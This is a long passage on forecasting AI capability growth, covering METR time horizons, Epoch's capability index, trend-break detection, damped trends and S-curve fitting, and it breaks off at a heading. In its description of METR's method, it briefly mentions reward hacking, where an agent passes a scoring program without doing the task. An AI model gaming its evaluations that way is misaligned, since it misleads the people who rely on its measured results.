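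The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. This holds fairly well, with some exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because splitting one test into two similar halves doubles its weight. Few models have done well on the newest tests, so the fit probably overestimates how hard those tests are. This affects the frontier most, because older tests no longer distinguish between the best models.

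Linear extrapolation has already been tested once on this scale. Ho and colleagues extended the linear trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A damped trend would have been further off. When they allowed the trend one break, the fit placed it in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. But the same procedure also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

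### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon instead ties capability to the time people need for a task. The measurement has five steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious passes for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.
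3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.
5. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, using models that set a record when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time.

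In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry writes the curve in the third step as:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. With a β that low, the model still has about a 40 percent chance of completing a 24-hour task.

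A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% time horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some runs but not others.

### Doubling times under two task suites

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (about 3.3× a year), and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

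In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite. The table gives the doubling times, with the equivalent yearly growth in brackets.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (3.6×) | 196 days (3.6×) |
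| From 2023 | 165 days (4.6×) | 131 days (6.9×) |
| From 2024 | 109 days (10×) | 89 days (17×) |

The top row is a weak test of the new suite because METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows, changing the tasks made growth look faster. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Its 95 percent intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 107 to 161 days on the new suite and 129 to 211 days on the old one.

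The starting date of the fit affects the estimated growth rate even more than the choice of task suite does. Under Time Horizon 1.1, a fit starting in 2024 gives a yearly growth factor almost five times as high as one starting in 2019, but it relies on only a few record-setting models.

### Twelve months ahead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 59 minutes. The table projects that horizon twelve months ahead, to the release of Opus 4.6, using the original seven-month doubling time and the faster four-month one that the 2025 paper suggested for 2024. It shows each projection with and without damping at a φ of 0.8 a year.

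| Rule | Forecast for February 2026 | Shortfall against 12 hours | Date the forecast reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-month doubling, damped | 2.5 hours | 4.7× | Mid-2028 |
| 7-month doubling, straight line | 3.2 hours | 3.7× | Spring 2027 |
| 4-month doubling, damped | 5.2 hours | 2.3× | Autumn 2026 |
| 4-month doubling, straight line | 7.9 hours | 1.5× | Spring 2026 |

Damping made both forecasts worse, but the choice of growth rate mattered more. Switching from the seven-month trend to the four-month trend added 4.7 hours to the forecast, while removing the damping from the seven-month trend added only 0.7. A forecaster alert to breakpoints would have done best by trusting the faster rate. There was little data for that rate in early 2025, though, so ignoring it was defensible.

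The result doesn't depend entirely on the large jump to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, its predecessor, came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon of 5.3 hours. For that date, the four-month line gives about 4.7 hours, the seven-month line 2.4 and the damped seven-month trend 2.0.

But the choice of task suite can change whether a forecast looks too high or too low. GPT-5 was released five and a half months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from the old suite's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the four-month line forecasts 2.4 hours for GPT-5, slightly above the 2.3 hours METR measured. On the new suite, the forecast is 2.6 hours, below the measured 3.6.

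The measurements are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which was already overtaking Cotra's January forecast. Both seven-month forecasts fall below that range. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new suite is 32 to 106 minutes. If the true value were 106 minutes, the seven-month line would reach 5.8 hours, just inside the range for Opus 4.6, but the damped version would reach 4.6 hours and still fall below it.

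That explanation requires a large error for the earlier model and an error in the opposite direction for the later one. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, notes in a METR post that errors for different models are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

### How firm the 12-hour figure is

Opus 4.6 is close to the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. No task takes a person more than 30 hours. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Because the suite has few long tasks, the curve fitted to a strong model's results depends heavily on assumptions.

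METR found one mistake in those assumptions in March 2026. Its fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length for a strong model and tends to cross at a shorter length for a weak one, so the mistake exaggerated both the latest horizons and their growth. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

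Barry then tried other reasonable changes. The table shows some of their effects on Opus 4.6, starting from the corrected estimate.

| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

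Counterintuitively, crediting the model with more successes shortens its horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

Barry also adjusts for errors in task lengths, estimating that 80 percent of the lengths set by judgment are within a factor of four of the truth. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve them. Barry added further random errors to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to an error of zero. The result is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

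Models may have been trained on public tasks, which could inflate their scores. Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent on three public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.5 had scored 0, 25 and 50 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and Barry suspects that the gains are genuine and reflect a strength in optimisation problems. But a handful of tasks still accounts for almost five hours of the headline figure.

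If the task length was a little over seven hours, the four-month line would have been accurate to within 10 percent. If it was 5 hours 20 minutes, the damped four-month trend would have been almost exactly right. The seven-month line is too low under all of these analyses, and damping it makes it lower still. So after the corrections there is still evidence for faster growth, but no longer evidence against mild damping of the faster rate.

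### Unequal steps on the scale of human time

Every doubling of task length takes up the same space on METR's chart, which suggests that each is an equal step in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which models solve it, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time humans take. METR's method instead assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of that time.

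The flexible curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted success on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, and most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

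Models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. Even steady gains in ability would have doubled task length unusually quickly there. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may come from the task-length scale rather than from faster progress.

But the effect on METR's published trend is probably small. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates almost match METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart works much like an index of ability, even though its axis is in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

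The flat stretch also cannot explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, because all of that growth took place above 30 minutes. The problem for forecasters is tasks longer than about 30 hours, where nobody has measured how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a human. If the curve is flat there, horizons could jump from days to months with little gain in ability, and if it is steep, they could stall while ability keeps rising.

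Kwa also argues that horizons might accelerate because an AI that could do any task a person can do would have no finite horizon, so growth would eventually have to be faster than exponential. A damped trend rules this out by construction. If the trend starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a seven-month doubling time and a φ of 0.8, the horizon can never exceed 114 hours, or about three working weeks. But Kwa's argument doesn't establish when the acceleration would begin. In one forecasting model that Kwa discusses, different assumptions about how the growth rate changes can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

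### Anthropic's models since October 2025

METR added the last Time Horizon 1.1 point to its public chart in May 2026, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It added its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day. For evidence on more recent progress, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

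METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

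A straight line drawn in October 2025 would have forecast one year's worth of earlier progress over the following year, and a damped trend with a φ of 0.8 would have forecast 0.8 years' worth. METR's estimate is nearly two years' worth, and even its lowest alternative estimate is above both forecasts. The earlier period wasn't slow for the field, since it falls almost entirely after the April 2024 break that Ho and colleagues found.

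The finding is weaker as evidence about AI in general, because the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

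METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which fits the steady compute trend since 2020. Someone forecasting capability from compute alone would have missed the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is a reason not to damp Anthropic's recent trend, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

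### Longer tasks and messier work

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did less well where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

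Time horizons have always varied by type of work. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. METR's earlier study of other domains found similar exponential trends from different starting points, so a shorter horizon doesn't by itself imply slower growth. A forecaster can allow for such a gap by shifting the trend line down. At a four-month doubling time, a 40-fold gap is a delay of about 21 months.

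*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that growth also differs, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

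If that difference in growth persists, forecasts of real research work will need a lower slope, regardless of benchmark results. So far, the evidence for the difference is four months of data from one company. Even on the faster METR trend, task length would have doubled only once in that time.

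## Detecting breaks in AI trends and forecasting after them

A few months of unusual growth can reflect a lasting change in the trend or just chance. A forecaster who allows for trend breaks has to judge which it is while there are still few data on the new trend, and then decide how much of the older data to keep.

### Fitting a line with one bend

Segmented regression fits two straight lines that meet at the break:

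score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero until the break date T, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested 5,000 possible break dates on 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025 and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. The ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

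A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit proves little. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for every extra parameter:

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of points, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters, and a lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters. A bend adds a second slope and a break date, which raises the penalty by 5.7 with 17 points. The bend also cut the squared errors by about 40 percent, which more than offset the penalty and left the BIC 3.4 lower than the straight line's. Epoch AI converts this difference into odds of roughly 6 to 1 for a break, if both models were equally plausible beforehand.

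The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new slope could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations may be gradual.

Statisticians also have formal tests for breaks, and *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) lists several. The Chow test of 1960 compares the fit with and without a break at a date chosen in advance. If the date is unknown, an analyst can repeat the test at every candidate date and take the largest result. The largest of many results is often large by chance, so it has to exceed a higher threshold, which Andrews derived in 1993. The CUSUM test adds up forecast errors as they arrive and signals a break when the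 total drifts too far from zero. Bai and Perron's method can find several breaks in one series.

### A break with few points after it

Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for three years and then by 16 points a year. One record-setting model appears each quarter, and scores typically scatter about 3 points around the trend, as they do for the ECI. The table shows the average results a forecaster would get after the break. The gain in fit is how much the first term of BIC falls, and the slope errors are in points a year.

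| Quarters since the break | Gain in fit | BIC penalty | Slope error, all data | Slope error, data since the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

BIC does not favor a break until the fifth quarter, although growth has doubled. From the third quarter, a line fitted to only the new data gives a better slope than one fitted to all the data, so a forecaster who waits for BIC uses the worse slope for about half a year. But a forecaster who switches after one quarter does much worse than one who ignores the break, and nobody knows the break date at that stage.

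### How much old data to keep

The last two columns illustrate the trade-off that Pesaran and Timmermann analyse. Data from before a break bias the forecast toward the old trend, but using only the few data points since the break makes it noisy. They show that keeping some older data can reduce the expected squared error, although the standard advice is to use only data from after the break.

In their simplest case, a single predictor with variance ω² has a coefficient that changes from β₁ to β₂, and the noise has variance σ². With v₁ observations from before the break and v in total, the expected squared error is:

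σ² + ω²(β₁ − β₂)² × v₁(v₁ + 2) ÷ (v(v + 2)) + σ² ÷ (v − 2)

The first term is unavoidable noise, the second is the bias from old data, and the third is the error from estimating the coefficient on a limited sample. With five observations since the break, adding two older ones cuts the third term from 0.33σ² to 0.20σ². This reduces the total error unless the break shifts a typical forecast by more than about one σ. With 20 observations since the break, adding two older ones helps only if the shift is below about 0.6σ.

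The formula doesn't apply exactly to a trend line, where an error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further ahead the forecast goes, but its general conclusions are still useful. Old data are more useful when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the series was less noisy before the break than after. For the ECI, few records followed the 2024 break at first, which is a reason to keep old data, but the scores of the earliest models are the least certain, which is a reason to drop them. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* adds that the best window depends on whether the break makes the series more or less persistent.

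Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window with at least two to three times as many observations as unknown parameters, which means four to six points for a straight line. Several of the AI price series barely have that many points in total. They also suggest fitting the same model over windows of different lengths and averaging the forecasts, either equally or with more weight on windows that have produced accurate forecasts, so that the forecaster doesn't need to date the break. Averaging should work best when breaks are small, and choosing a single window should work best when they are large and obvious.

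### Restarting the forecast from recent data

Forecasters can also use methods that recover from breaks without detecting them. If a series shifts to a new level, a model tied to the old level misses by the same amount every period. A model of the changes from one period to the next makes one large error and then continues from the new level. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015) study such methods for shifts in level, including smoothed versions, in *Robust approaches to forecasting*.

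A change in slope is harder to recover from, because the forecaster has to replace the growth rate as well as the level. Projecting the latest change adapts immediately but is very noisy. In the worked example, its typical slope error is 17 points a year, the same as in the table's first row.

In *Card forecasts for M4*, Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020) describe Card, a compromise they entered in the M4 competition. Card averages two simple forecasts. The first, Delta, calculates average growth after discarding the largest changes, so that up to three big breaks cannot distort it. Delta then projects either this average or growth over the last six periods, whichever is smaller, or zero growth if the two have opposite signs. The second, Rho, is an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the one before. When the series has no stable level to return to, Rho uses the cautious end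 of a 90 percent interval for the growth rate. Card then fits a richer model to the averaged forecasts, which mainly improves the seasonal pattern.

According to Climate Econometrics' *Card forecasts for M4* (2019), the method ranked ninth for accuracy among the 50 entrants who completed all the forecasts, third for its forecast ranges and first on hourly series.

However, Delta adjusts to a slowdown within about six periods but is slow to reflect a speed-up, because it always uses the smaller growth rate and discards the largest gains. In the worked example, a year after growth doubles to 16 points a year, Delta would still project about 8.6 points a year. Such low projections suited M4's mostly slow and noisy series, but they would have missed the 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities.

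Castle and colleagues recommend averaging forecasts from robust devices with other forecasts and updating estimates after a forecast fails. They also recommend damping growth rates, so a forecaster can both damp a trend and adapt to breaks.

### Three eras of training compute

Training compute has one break that is hard to dispute and another that probably misled forecasters. Sevilla and colleagues divided 70 years of machine learning into three eras:

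| Era | Models | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The speed-up around 2010 is large, and many models came after it. Starting the second era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes that era's doubling time by only about 0.1 months.

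The third era is a separate group of very large models that starts with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, while smaller models continue on the earlier trend. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times, between 10.3 and 11.6 months. Still, the researchers said they were not confident in the division and that the slower growth might be noise. They also considered a single trend for all models that slowed only slightly, from a doubling time of 3.7 months before December 2017 to 4.5 months afterward.

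The doubts were justified, because compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. A doubling time of 9.9 months is growth of 2.3× a year, with an interval of 1.6× to 2.9×. A forecaster who extrapolated the large-scale trend for four years would have underestimated compute by a factor of about 20. The interval reflected chance scatter among the chosen models and errors in their compute estimates, but not the possibility that they were the wrong models to extrapolate.

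### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most direct test of AI capability forecasts that account for trend breaks. It covers four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each series.

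| Curve | Assumption about growth |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Logarithmic speed-up | Accelerates slowly |
| Quadratic | Accelerates steadily |
| Power law | Accelerates as a power of time |
| Exponential | Accelerates by a constant percentage |
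| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch used a rolling-origin test with an expanding window, so each new fit kept all the earlier data and added one observation. The first cut-offs ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score, chosen in advance, was the root mean square error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch also prepared each series in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting models or only the major developers' numbered releases. To check the rankings, it dropped individual observations or short blocks of data to see whether the winner changed.

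Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on each series, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break.

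None of the eight curves was damped. Six could not slow down at all, and the other two could slow down only by switching to a flatter line. The test is therefore evidence for acceleration over constant growth, but it doesn't compare either with damping. That comparison would be difficult over six months, because at 15 points a year, a φ of 0.8 lowers the ECI forecast by only a little over one point, well within the scatter of the scores.

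The winning curve also relied on hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models, could not have fitted a line to them. The piecewise line better represents real forecasting, because its break was selected with BIC using only the data in each window. The three series that accelerated are also not independent, because the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index, and the same few models set records on all three.

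### When the 2024 break became detectable

Epoch's published ECI scores allow its segmented regression to be repeated with earlier cut-offs. The last column shows how strongly BIC favors a break over a straight line.

| Latest record-setting model | Records so far | BIC margin for a break |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 11 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 April 2025 | 12 | −1.4 |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 13 | +0.2 |
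| o3-pro, June 2025 | 14 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17 | +3.4 |

At the end of 2024, the best-fitting break was a slowdown in March 2022. BIC first favored a speed-up, and only barely, on 16 April 2025, a year after the estimated date of the break. That lag understates the real delay, because Epoch did not introduce the index until October 2025.

In simulations, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Scores in their example settings scatter by the equivalent of about 1.2 ECI points, less than half the scatter among the real records. Noise affected detection time most in their tests. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection about four times slower. Their method would not have flagged the 2024 break, because the slope rose 1.95-fold and their threshold was 2.

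Detecting the break would have helped a forecaster in April 2025 less than one might expect. The single line rose 10 points a year and the post-break line rose 17. The table compares forecasts from that date with the leading scores in November 2025 and September 2026. The September 2026 score, from Epoch AI, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and comes from a later version of the index. "Restarted" means the forecast begins at o3's score of 147 instead of on the fitted line.

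| Forecast made on 16 April 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 148 | 157 |
| Single line, restarted | 153 | 161 |
| Single line, restarted and damped (φ = 0.8) | 152 | 158 |
| Post-break line, restarted | 157 | 171 |
| Post-break line, restarted and damped (φ = 0.8) | 155 | 165 |
| Actual | 154 | 166 |

Over seven months, restarting the single line from the latest score removed most of its error without any break detection. Over 17 months, restarting was not enough, and forecasts using the single-line and post-break slopes each missed by about 5 points, in opposite directions. Damping the post-break slope gave the most accurate 17-month forecast, while damping the single line made its forecast worse. These results come from only one forecast origin, and the post-break slope was steep and based on six models, which made it a good candidate for damping.

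METR's series gives a similar date for the break but also shows how unstable such dates are. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, refits the trend repeatedly, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. Half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at or before the start of 2023. Epoch puts the break in METR's series in October 2024, about six months later than the post's median. If growth sped up in spring 2024, reasoning models cannot be the whole cause, because several models released before them were already on the faster trend. Epoch notes that around the same time, developers also expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

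### The cost of a false alarm

If growth had not really changed, a forecaster who switched to the post-break line in April 2025 would have added about 7 unwarranted ECI points for each year ahead. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. By their formula, 7 points correspond to roughly a threefold difference in time horizon. Ignoring a real break would produce an error of about the same size in the other direction, so neither mistake is clearly safer.

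How much to trust an alarm depends on how common breaks are. Ho and colleagues' false-alarm rate averaged 38 percent across simulations, with a range of 14 to 54 percent. Suppose the method catches every real break and raises a false alarm in 38 percent of periods without one. An alarm is then right 72 percent of the time if half of all periods contain a break, but only 40 percent of the time if one in five does. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using alarms to prompt further investigation. This much uncertainty is also a reason for forecasters to average the old and new slopes, much as Pesaran and Timmermann average across windows.

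A real break can also produce a slope too steep to extrapolate for long. Epoch AI fitted breakpoints to OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents and found it doubling monthly, which would mean growth of about 4,100-fold if it continued for a year. Growth can also slow after a break. Epoch found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023.

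Another possible break came in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model showed about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but was roughly on trend according to outside estimates of its score on Epoch's version. He thought the most plausible explanations were chance or an unusually large training run, since a single model could hardly change the estimated trend. Treating Mythos as noise was reasonable given the public data that spring, but METR later found an acceleration at Anthropic, so a forecast of the company's progress that treated Mythos as noise would have been too low.

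## Fitting S-curves before growth has slowed

In a damped-trend forecast, the forecaster's choice of φ sets the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve, or S-curve, instead estimates the ceiling from the data. This works well only once growth has clearly slowed, because before then curves with very different ceilings fit the data about equally well.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

The logistic curve is:

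y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k the initial growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection point, where y is half of L. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from an equivalent equation for growth:

growth rate of y = k × (1 − y ÷ L)

At 1 percent of the ceiling L, the series grows at 99 percent of its initial rate k. At 10 percent, it still grows at 90 percent of that rate, and the rate does not halve until the inflection point. Early data therefore show k clearly, but L hardly affects them.

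The table compares two logistic curves with an exponential. All three start at 1 and initially grow about 3× a year.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 4 | 45 | 75 | 81 |
| 5 | 71 | 196 | 243 |
| 6 | 88 | 422 | 729 |
| 8 | 99 | 868 | 6,561 |

The two logistic curves differ by 7 percent after two years and by a factor of almost nine after eight years. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon spans more than a factor of three. A single measurement with that much uncertainty couldn't distinguish the curves until about year five, when the lower one is already at 71 percent of its ceiling.

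The two ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but the inflection points are only about two years apart. The lower curve reaches its inflection point after 4.2 years and the higher one after 6.3, because a series that triples each year grows tenfold in about two years.

This example assumes that growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues also construct S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so even perfect data up to that point contain no information about the ceiling. Early data can be similarly uninformative when a technology spreads first among enthusiasts and later among everyone else, because early sales depend only on the enthusiasts. Two of the epidemics that Sandberg and colleagues simulated differed widely in people's immunity and in incubation periods, but produced the same case numbers for 18 days before diverging sharply.

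### Ceiling errors in simulations and real forecasts

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Modis's *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) gives the confidence level as 95 percent.

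A short record can do much worse. Suppose a forecaster has 11 evenly spaced measurements, the first at 1 percent of the ceiling, and each is typically 10 percent off. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a fitted curve gives roughly these errors:

| Latest measurement, as a share of the ceiling | Typical error in the estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 10% | Factor of 25 |
| 25% | Factor of 2.3 |
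| 50% | Factor of 1.3 |
| 75% | Factor of 1.15 |

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found the same pattern in a logistic growth model. Early and middle data were enough to estimate the growth rate but left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. With only middle and late data, the growth rate was instead hard to estimate.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis warns that a fitted curve flattens as early as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, Modis fits each series several times with different weights and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates turned out to be 18 percent too low after ten years. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same bias and notes that some researchers don't trust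 any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

Sandberg and colleagues explain that, until growth slows, the bias tends to keep the estimated inflection point close to the date of the forecast, which puts the estimated ceiling at about twice the current level. They suggest treating this ceiling as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if there is reason to expect obstacles to build up quickly as soon as growth begins.

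Oil production is the main example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970, and that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent world peak ever since, but production has kept rising. These forecasts failed even though the data are good and forecasters had a sound reason to expect a peak, since the supply of oil is finite.

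Knowing more about the process helps in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and fitted five noisy points from it, the last at about 27 percent of the ceiling. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test was generous because they allowed only estimates between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

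Comparisons on real series have mostly been between different S-curves. *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) fitted 17 growth curves to 20 years of data on telephone ownership in 15 countries and scored them on the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic and two other simple curves clearly beat more elaborate ones. But Trappey and Wu (2008) found that a logistic with a moving ceiling fitted data on short-lived electronic products much better than the simple logistic did.

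Forecasters can't safely choose a curve just because it fits the data best. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, listed 29 models that researchers had proposed for technology time series. They simulated data from known models and found that measures of fit were a poor guide to which model had produced the data.

### An inflection point dated June 2025

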